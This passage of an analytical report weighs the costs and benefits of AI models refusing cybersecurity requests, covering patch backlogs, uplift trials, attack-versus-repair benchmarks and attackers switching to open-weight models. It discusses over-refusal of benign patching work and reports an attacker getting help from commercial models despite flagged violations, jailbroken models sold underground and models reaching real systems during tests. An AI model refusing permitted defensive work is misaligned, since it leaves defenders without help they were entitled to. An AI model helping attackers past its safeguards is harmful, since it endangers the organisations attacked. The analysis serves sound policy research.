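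A model that partially refuses, by writing a patch but not helping to test it, leaves p unchanged and lowers c. This moves the defender left in the table, possibly to a point where a complete refusal would have been safer. Rerunning the original proof of concept isn't enough to test a patch, because an agent that had it has usually made sure that its patch passes. Codex failed to repair 87 flaws in PatchBench, and the supplied exploit revealed only six of those failures, while variations on it revealed 39. Safety classifiers tend to block work like writing new variations of an exploit.

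### The queue in front of maintainers

A correct patch for a shared program doesn't protect most of its users until the program's maintainers release it. Many widely used open-source programs depend on a few maintainers, often volunteers, who now receive far more reports than they can handle.

The clearest figures come from Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gives its strongest security models to selected organisations and also searches open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its own search has found. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

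| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review, so some of them are probably false alarms.

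Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, got a harsher result from the public ledger that accompanies these totals. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The number marked as fixed had grown by only 15 since September, when he counted 202 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

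KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the figure of 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed". The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, but it is only 12% of the reports. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products with Anthropic's models and repaired without announcing it.

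The backlog is growing. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. Over the next 164 days Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if no more arrived. That count includes false alarms, so the real backlog is smaller. Maintainers have also had only a few weeks to deal with many of the reports.

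Different people sometimes find the same flaw. About 1,650 of the 7,349 ledger entries, more than a fifth, are duplicates. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If most of the duplicates arose that way, people now rediscover flaws more often than the 12.7% that Herr, Schneier and Morris measured in 2017, which would strengthen the case for helping defenders. But some of the duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeat reports of the same bug.

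Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Maintainers also can't rely on the severity labels to decide which reports to read first. In one analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

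Curl receives so many reports of low- and medium-severity flaws that, since 26 October, it has accepted them only as public posts. As a result, some flaws have become public earlier, and attackers can read about them before curl has fixed them.

### Whether help with repairs would shorten the queue

In May 2026 some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. That suggests they would welcome finished patches more than further reports.

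Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project in which dozens of the company's engineers worked directly with maintainers, using GPT-5.5-Cyber and other models. In the first week, they submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports to 19 projects. These figures count all submissions, whether or not the maintainers accepted them. Few volunteer projects could get help from dozens of security engineers.

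KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every finding, with evidence that the maintainer can reproduce, before sending it. By its own account, maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. Its search covers only 15 projects, so the comparison with Anthropic's 12% isn't a fair one. Still, maintainers may well act faster on a report that they don't have to verify from scratch. Checking findings also limits Anthropic, which said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

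Mierczuk and colleagues doubt that AI-written patches would save maintainers much work. They argue that someone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch usually understands it well enough to write one. Suppose that a maintainer needs four hours to write a patch and two hours to review one, and writes a new patch whenever the AI's is wrong. If 59% of the AI's patches are correct, each repair takes about 3.6 hours on average, a saving of 9%. If only 26% are correct, it takes almost five hours, longer than it would without the AI. For a simple flaw with a one-hour review and a 90% success rate, the average falls to 1.4 hours.

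Wheeler notes that many flaws can be fixed by changing one line or a few neighbouring ones, and that AI can be especially good at these fixes once somebody has said what needs fixing. AI could therefore fix much of the backlog and leave the hardest flaws to people.

Refusals don't explain the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws, because the maintainers already have the reports and Anthropic's rules treat the repair of an identified flaw as benign. The backlog weakens part of the argument for answering, since a model that refuses to find one more flaw in a popular open-source program prevents few timely repairs when thousands of reported flaws are already waiting for a patch. The loss is greater when the person asking can repair the code immediately, as an engineer working on a private product can.

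### Getting the patch installed

Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that the credit-rating company Moody's had found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The hijacked Ghost sites had gone without their update for a similar period, 80 days.

AI-written patches can do little about the time owners take to install them. Software makers took 52 days on average to fix a flaw in 2021, according to figures from Google's Project Zero that Shen and colleagues cite. Suppose a maker still takes 52 days and an owner then takes 90 to install the patch. If an AI model cut the maker's time to zero, the flaw would still be open for 90 of the original 142 days. Those 90 days are also the more dangerous, because attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit within hours.

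Owners delay installing patches for many reasons, such as not knowing that they run the program or worrying that an update will break something their business depends on. A model could help by listing the affected machines, reading the release notes and testing the update on a copy of the system. The patching tests measure none of this. Anthropic's rules class installing patches as benign, so refusing to help with it would normally be a false refusal. A false refusal at this stage could do more damage than one at the writing stage, because a working patch already exists and the owner only has to apply it.

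### What a 1.4% exploitation rate means

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm behind the figures attributes most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck's Glasswing analysis gives 93,450 published CVE records by 9 November. The difference is too large to be a week's growth, so the two totals probably cover slightly different things.

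Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has stayed roughly constant. The total number of recorded flaws has doubled, which at that rate means twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400 in 2026.

The risk to any one system differs from that share, partly because an organisation faces many flaws at once. Suppose 200 of the year's flaws affect its software, and each has an independent 1.4% chance of being exploited somewhere in the world. The chance that attackers exploit at least one is then 94%. If they reach 2% of the systems exposed to each exploited flaw, the chance that they hit this organisation through any of them is about 5%.

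Because attackers exploit so few flaws, a defender gains most by patching the right ones first. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, including one in Ghost. At the usual rate, they would have exploited about six. VulnCheck sees the low number as a sign that the findings are of little use to attackers. But with numbers this small, the difference could be luck, and some flaws may be unexploited because someone found and fixed them in time.

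### How much AI helps human defenders

Researchers have measured AI's help to attackers more directly than its help to defenders. When Anthropic's researchers tested models on Windows patches, they counted exploits that gave full control of a machine. In the patching tests, researchers counted patches that nobody had to release or install, and they tested models working alone rather than people working with them.

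Hack The Box, a company that trains security workers, compared teams with and without AI in a three-day competition with 36 challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The best AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges, and the best human-only teams solved 16%. Across all active teams, those with AI had a solve rate 3.2 times that of those without, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.7.

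The competition doesn't show how much of the difference AI caused. Nothing in the account suggests that the organisers randomly assigned teams to the two groups, and teams that chose to use AI agents may already have been more skilled or more determined. The challenges were also puzzles in which teams hunt for a hidden piece of text, often by breaking into something, so the same help might benefit attackers as much as defenders.

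AI helped some weaker teams solve more challenges, but weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Owners of small websites are probably more like these teams than the winning ones. They have the fewest alternatives when a model refuses to help, but they may also have the most trouble using its help.

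## How much the same abilities help attackers

In the break-even rule, s is the extra chance that an attack succeeds because of one particular model. It is a form of uplift, meaning how much better someone does with a model than with the tools they already have. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people who attack a system using AI with similar people who attack it without AI. Few studies have done this, and the two main ones used models from 2025.

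### RAND's randomised trial

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people who aren't expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial, in which 157 participants worked on hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI chatbots, which ran leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

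The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of tasks that made up a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the increases in completion rates were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

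Even an 18-point difference can be due to chance in small groups. If 24 of 40 novices finished a chain with AI and 17 of 40 finished it without, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +39 points, so AI might have had no effect or nearly doubled the novices' success rate. The trial is more informative about the harder chains, where AI clearly did not turn ordinary people into capable attackers.

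Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI seems to have given people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, rather than a boost at every step. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. They may also understate the help, because if some slow participants finished only because they had AI, their times would make the AI group look slower.

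Half of the participants with AI had a request refused (about 39 people, if 78 had AI), and 40% of those (about 16) had to ask again at least three times. The refusals made them less efficient. The trial therefore measured how much models with safeguards help attackers. The same models might have helped more without safeguards, but no group used them that way, so the difference is unknown.

### A smaller study of novices

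A script kiddie is an attacker with little skill who relies on tools that other people wrote. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied how much AI-written code helps such people. Their 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight small attack tasks, some with code from mid-2025 models and some with only the internet.

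Participants with the AI code got 0.88 of a step further on average than the internet-only group (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers compared the groups task by task and pooled the results. By that method, a participant with the AI code had a 59% chance of getting further than one without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference.

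The models in this study rarely refused, and weaker participants seemed to benefit most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers when they used it. Part of that gain may be luck, since people who do badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next whatever help they get. But RAND's novices also gained more than its technical participants, so both studies suggest that AI mainly helps the least skilled attackers.

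### The same challenges, given to an AI agent

A few months after the trial ended, RAND ran its challenges again with Claude Code, which can carry out commands on a computer as well as suggest them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the people in the trial had had eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only occasionally, when programs froze.

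The two results don't conflict, because the retest used newer models and also removed the person from most of the work. Someone with a chatbot has to understand its suggestion, type it in, notice what went wrong and describe the problem accurately, and a novice can fail at any of these steps. An agent runs the command itself, reads the error and tries something else. RAND changed both the models and how they were used, so the retest can't separate the two effects.

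The trial compared people with and without AI, while the retest had no comparison group and no novices. The researchers inferred that a novice who could install Claude Code could get the same results. That seems reasonable for these challenges, given how little the prompts contained. In at least one case, though, a model saved time and money by building on another model's earlier progress on the target.

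AISI estimates how quickly models are improving from the length of the security tasks they can complete, measured by how long human experts take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Newer models have exceeded AISI's projections. A measurement of s from late 2025 is therefore a poor guide to its value in December 2026.

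Neither RAND study had anyone defending the targets, as a security team would, by watching for odd behaviour, cutting off the intruder or changing passwords. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need active defenders, and point out that attack-only tests leave out whatever AI does for the defence.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on 23 contests in which two teams of AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. All of the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4, which is now more than a year old. On average, they patched a vulnerability in 54.3% of cases and broke into the other side's system in 28.3%. The first figure counts patches whether or not the team kept every intruder out. The most common result was a draw in which neither team captured anything.

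Realistic networks are harder to attack than puzzles, even when nobody defends them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests models on 15 real web applications and eight imitation company networks. In June, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 16.1% of the tasks that required breaking into an application and 31.7% of those that began after a break-in. By December, two AI models had solved the hardest practice network AISI has built, although nobody had planted a flaw in it, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This result shows that a model can carry out a whole operation on a difficult network, but not how often one would succeed against a company that was defending itself.

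### Whether attack or repair leads

Defenders can use these agents too, so an attack score means little without a repair score. Several research groups have given a model a set of flaws and scored it separately on exploiting and repairing them.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 flaws that companies had paid people to report. OpenAI's o3, running in the company's Codex coding tool, repaired 90% of them and exploited 47.5%. Much of the gap between repair and exploitation came from the tool. In a simpler agent that the researchers built, o3 repaired only 35% and exploited 37.5%. The model also refused 14.1% of the time in Codex but almost never in the simpler agent, which may have lowered its exploitation rate in Codex.

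In testing, AI agents have been better at exploiting flaws in smart contracts than at repairing them. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests both skills. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and repaired 41.5%. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the attack score at 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. OpenAI's explanation for the gap between attack and repair is that an attacking agent has a clear goal and can keep trying until the money is gone, while a repairing agent has to remove a subtle flaw without breaking anything else. The scores are approximate, because the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found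 that at least four of the test's supposedly severe flaws could not be exploited in practice.

In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recreated real thefts from smart contracts and got a similar result with newer models. They scored attacks by how much of the original thief's profit the agent could reproduce, and they counted a repair only if it stopped the theft and still let legitimate transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of the thefts, but nearly all of them also blocked some or all legitimate transactions, and only 1.1% met both conditions.

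Only 153 of the 541 thefts that Huang and colleagues collected involved a contract whose owner could update it. The other contracts can't be patched, so a model that helps attackers exploit them can't also help owners repair them. A developer could still find the flaw before putting a contract on the blockchain.

In the most direct comparison, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues gave three AI systems the same 209 published flaws, with the same crash reports for both attacking and defending.

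| Test | Model | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 flaws with rewards (Zhang and colleagues) | o3 in Codex | 47.5% | 90% |
| 40 flaws with rewards (Zhang and colleagues) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| 120 smart-contract flaws (The Decoder) | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 41.5% |
| Thefts from smart contracts (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| 209 published flaws (Heldt and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 96% | 85% |
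| 209 published flaws (Heldt and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 57% |
| 209 published flaws (Heldt and colleagues) | GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 84% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the only one of the three systems that repaired more of the 209 flaws than it exploited, and that difference could be due to chance. It appears better suited to defense mainly because it was worse at exploiting flaws. It repaired almost as many as GPT-5.5 (175 against 178) but exploited 40 fewer.

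Heldt and colleagues also tested seven systems on flaws with no public description or fix, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. Attack scores were higher in three of the five test environments and repair scores in two. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 out of 1 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 and 0.23. The researchers then ran GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, and got 15 usable pairs of attack and repair scores. The repair score was higher in three pairs, the attack score in three, and nine were tied. In their cryptography tests, repair scores were clearly higher.

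Models score higher at attack in some tests and at repair in others. Since early 2026, the strongest models have more often scored higher at attack, and the 2025 result that favoured repair depended heavily on the coding tool.

Repair scores also depend on how strict the checks are. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the repair tasks in another test, SEC-bench, but Shen and colleagues warn that this test tries only one exploit against each patch. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 points in the defenders' work where the original exploit no longer worked, and found that another exploit still succeeded at 92 of them. When an attacking agent could read each patch and respond, it won 115 of 117 rounds. Those wins include rounds in which the patch broke the program, so the attacker got around fewer than 115 sound repairs.

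Even if AI models scored equally well at attack and defence, attackers would have an advantage because they can see whether an exploit worked. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. A defender can also ask for ten patches but may not be able to tell which are correct.

The newest defensive scores are fairly high. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 agents on finding and repairing flaws planted in real programs, without telling them what or where the flaws were. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts, Gemini 4 Argon in 65.0%, GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 57.6% at about four cents an attempt. When each had four tries, the three best agents solved 226 of the 250 tasks between them. Refusals counted as failures, so the scores reflect willingness as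 well as skill. The study didn't score attacks on the same flaws, so its results can't show whether defence has caught up with attack.

### What an attacker learns from a repair

When a model repairs a file, the user learns what was wrong and where, but doesn't get a working exploit. Zhang and colleagues' results give some idea of how much that knowledge helps an attacker. With no information about the flaws, Claude Code found and exploited a flaw in 5% of tasks. With a full description of a particular flaw, it succeeded in 57.5%. For o3 in Codex, the figures were 12.5% and 47.5%. The description included more than a patch would reveal, such as exactly what the exploit had to achieve, so a repair would probably help an attacker less than these differences suggest.

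Hints have had mixed effects on newer models' attacks, and they are less useful to a model that can find the flaw by itself. In *AgentCyberRange*, more concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate at breaking into web applications from 16.1% to 33.0%. But when Heldt and colleagues told GPT-6 Sol where in the code to look, its attack score improved in one pair of runs, fell in two and stayed the same in four.

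Finding the flaw is often the hardest step for a defender as well. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 920 old flaws in open-source programs. When GPT-5.4 received a proof of concept and a crash report, it produced an acceptable patch for 87.1% of the flaws. When it received only the code, it found and triggered a flaw in 67.9% of cases and went on to repair it in 65.9% of all cases, so once it had found something, it almost always produced a patch that passed the tests. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes a similar conclusion from EVMbench's creators, that discovery was "the primary bottleneck" for smart contracts.

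A patch gives an attacker very little if the user already knows about the flaw and describes it. But when the user asks the model to find and fix whatever is wrong, the answer may reveal a flaw, and finding it may have been the step the attacker was least able to do alone.

An attack on an organisation also involves choosing a target, moving from the first compromised computer to the valuable ones, avoiding detection and using whatever is stolen. A patch doesn't help an attacker do any of these things. RAND's attack chains and AISI's practice networks test much more than the ability to repair code, so an agent's success on them is a good reason to refuse to run an attack but a weak one to refuse to fix code.

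### More attacks and more successful attacks

Real attacks are harder to study than tests because attackers know the most about them. The fullest public account comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose reports changed over autumn 2026.

In September Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates by then, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned that Britain could face an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. Experts had still not seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly found flaws, Martin (2026) reported in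 *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using AI agents with software designed for authorised security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". But the attacks had become faster, cheaper, more numerous and more persistent.

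The two November statements can both be true because they describe different quantities. AI-assisted attacks can become more common when criminals start using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Investigators may also have become better at recognising AI's involvement. Neither change would increase the total number of attacks.

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts by hand and 5% succeed, for 50 break-ins. If AI lets them make 3,000 attempts and only 4% succeed, there are 120 break-ins, even though each attempt is less likely to work. The NCSC's "marked rise" refers to attacks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of them caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. But a rise in attacks doesn't show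 whether the share that succeed went up or down.

In the break-even rule, an attacker who uses AI to reach more systems raises n, the number of systems hit, rather than s. The NCSC's account fits a higher n better than a higher s. A higher n can matter just as much, because the threshold depends on the product of n and s.

Where measurements are missing, some researchers have modelled attacks instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides an attack's estimated chance of success with AI by its estimated chance without AI. This ratio was above one for all but two of the kinds of attack modelled. It can't replace s, though. If AI raises an attacker's chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, the ratio is 2 but s is only 0.1 percentage points. If AI raises the chance from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and s is 20 points.

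CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is encouraging for organisations that install patches promptly, but less so for owners like those of the hijacked Ghost sites, who had left an available fix uninstalled for 80 days. If attackers are mostly using old weaknesses, help with installing known patches would prevent many of these attacks without telling attackers anything new. The NCSC's evidence therefore supports answering requests for such help, even though it also shows that attackers are benefiting from AI.

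There is also evidence that agents can break into real systems, some of it from tests that went wrong. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means, as Martin reported in September. The best known case was the intrusion at Hugging Face. The server that Google's analysts found, which held an automated exploit system and victims' stolen data, is closer to ordinary crime than these test cases are.

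*Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarizes an Anthropic report on AI misuse that covers 832 accounts. About 560 (67.3%) were used to write malware, and about 54 (6.5%) were used to help attackers move through networks they had already broken into. One state-sponsored group turned Claude Code into a system that could carry out attacks by itself.

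These requests were for help with attacks, not repairs. An attacker who asked for a patch to learn about a flaw would look like any other programmer, so Anthropic might never count that account. The figures also don't measure whether the attacks worked. And Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models, which more sophisticated attackers may avoid because Anthropic can observe them there.

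## Whether refusing stops attackers or sends them elsewhere

An attacker whom Claude refuses can try another model, including one that nobody monitors. A refusal therefore prevents only what the attacker can't soon do another way with the money and effort they are willing to spend. A refusal's counterfactual value is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened if Claude had helped.

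Suppose a low-skilled attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into a company with the best commercial model, 8% with a free open-weight model and 2% without AI. If the commercial model refuses and the attacker switches to the free one, the refusal has lowered the chance by only two percentage points. If the attacker gives up on AI instead, it has lowered the chance by eight. Call the three chances a, b and c, and let g be the share of refused attackers who give up on AI. The s in the break-even rule is then

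s = g × (a − c) + (1 − g) × (a − b).

If three in ten attackers give up, s is 3.8 percentage points, but it falls to zero if they all switch to the free model and that model is just as good.

The formula applies only if the model refuses. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of questionable skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten policy violations, and the hacker still got the help in the end. Refusals made almost no difference to this attacker, though Anthropic's later safeguards on Fable 5 are much stricter.

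### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and AISI, a British institute, have each estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, which run only on their developers' servers. Epoch AI's estimates appear in *Open-weight models*, and AISI's appear in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
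|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's 2026 range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well in June as Opus 4.6 had in February. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

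A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI calculated in February that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of six and a half months would mean that the best closed models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

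The lag also depends on the task. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in August on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests the harder job of developing exploits. An attacker who wants to find a known flaw may do just as well with the open-weight model, while one who needs a difficult exploit may have to wait for a better one.

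Switching to an open-weight model can also save money. At list prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek didn't get as far. The attacker will also meet few refusals. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

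### What attackers use instead

In November, Britain's NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks and attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin). The resellers sell access to commercial models. Underground markets also offer jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

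The trade in resold access shows that a ban doesn't keep every criminal away from a commercial model. It also suggests that open-weight models aren't yet a perfect substitute, because few criminals would pay for a commercial model if a free one were as good and as convenient.

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek to find targets and start attacks without human help. The researchers could read the AI agent's files because it had accidentally put them on the open internet, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. The attacker also had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but made only limited use of them, Cybersecurity Dive reports. DeepSeek tried and failed to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The attacks that Unit 42 confirmed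 as successful involved manual work.

This attacker clearly had DeepSeek as a substitute for the American models, but the published accounts don't show that a refusal led the attacker to choose it. DeepSeek is cheap, and the attacker may simply have preferred it. Cisco Talos's claim that banned state hackers moved to models running on their own machines is more direct evidence of substitution.

The sequence is clearer in a case that didn't involve hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. A well-funded government organisation could presumably plan a campaign without AI, so the case is weak evidence of what a lone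 criminal would do.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June might have been a natural experiment, since it took two strong models away from everyone at once. Katie Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the withdrawal inconvenienced adversaries but didn't slow them down, because they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. She gives no data to support this. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, so probably not many attackers had come to depend on it.

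SANS, a security training organisation, says that sophisticated attackers had combined several models into working systems long before Fable or Mythos existed, and that many defenders are less able to do so. If that is right, losing one model hurts defenders more than attackers.

### What a refusal still costs an attacker

Some attackers are unsophisticated. The researchers Axios interviewed in July said restricted access had helped keep criminals from adopting AI, along with high costs and little incentive to change tactics. They also thought these barriers were starting to fall, so g was probably higher in 2025 than it is now.

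Nobody has published how many attackers give up after a refusal. In RAND's trial, refusals made people less efficient, but the participants were volunteers who couldn't keep any stolen money, so criminals may be more persistent.

Police operations against malware suppliers offer a rough comparison, because they also force criminals to find a substitute. Uren writes that after one series of takedowns, the malware service SystemBC reappeared within three months, Bumblebee within five and DanaBot within six. When police shut down the password-stealing service Rhadamanthys in November 2025, its customers could buy newer alternatives but had to spend time rebuilding their attacks around them. The takedowns also made criminals more suspicious of each other. A refused attacker who only has to download another model probably loses less time than these criminals did, though one who has built a system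 around Claude could lose more.

A developer that monitors its service can also ban attackers and share what it learns about them. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) describes accounts that the company banned after linking them to known hacking groups. Someone had reportedly used the email address behind at least one account to send phishing messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in some cases passing what it learned to authorities and other companies. A developer can't ban an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, and it has no records of that use to help it warn the victims.

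Bans can come too late. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain. In another breach, the attackers took only hours to go from first access to bulk data theft. In cases this fast, a refusal has the advantage of taking effect before the attack.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos in this period, only on its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5's strict safeguards may be the reason, but the model had been available for only about two months, the attackers were managing well enough with Opus, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The attackers' use of Opus suggests that commercial models have some appeal even when free ones are available.

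### What a six-month lead is worth

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" because defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before anyone can download models with the same abilities. How much this time helps defenders depends on how fast people install patches.

Suppose that a new model can find and exploit a kind of flaw that no other model can, and that 100,000 systems have one. A patch is ready on the first day, and each month the owners of 20% of the remaining systems install it. This rate is an assumption for illustration. If developers keep the ability from attackers for six months, the number of systems still exposed at the end is

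100,000 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 26,000.

About 74,000 systems have received the patch in time. But the same restriction may deny owners the help they would have used to install it. If the monthly patching rate falls to 10%, 53,000 systems are still exposed after six months, twice as many as at the original rate.

The totals below compare this with leaving the ability unrestricted. They count system-months until every system has the patch. One system-month is one unpatched system that attackers with the ability can reach for one month. In the right-hand column, the monthly rate returns to 20% after six months.

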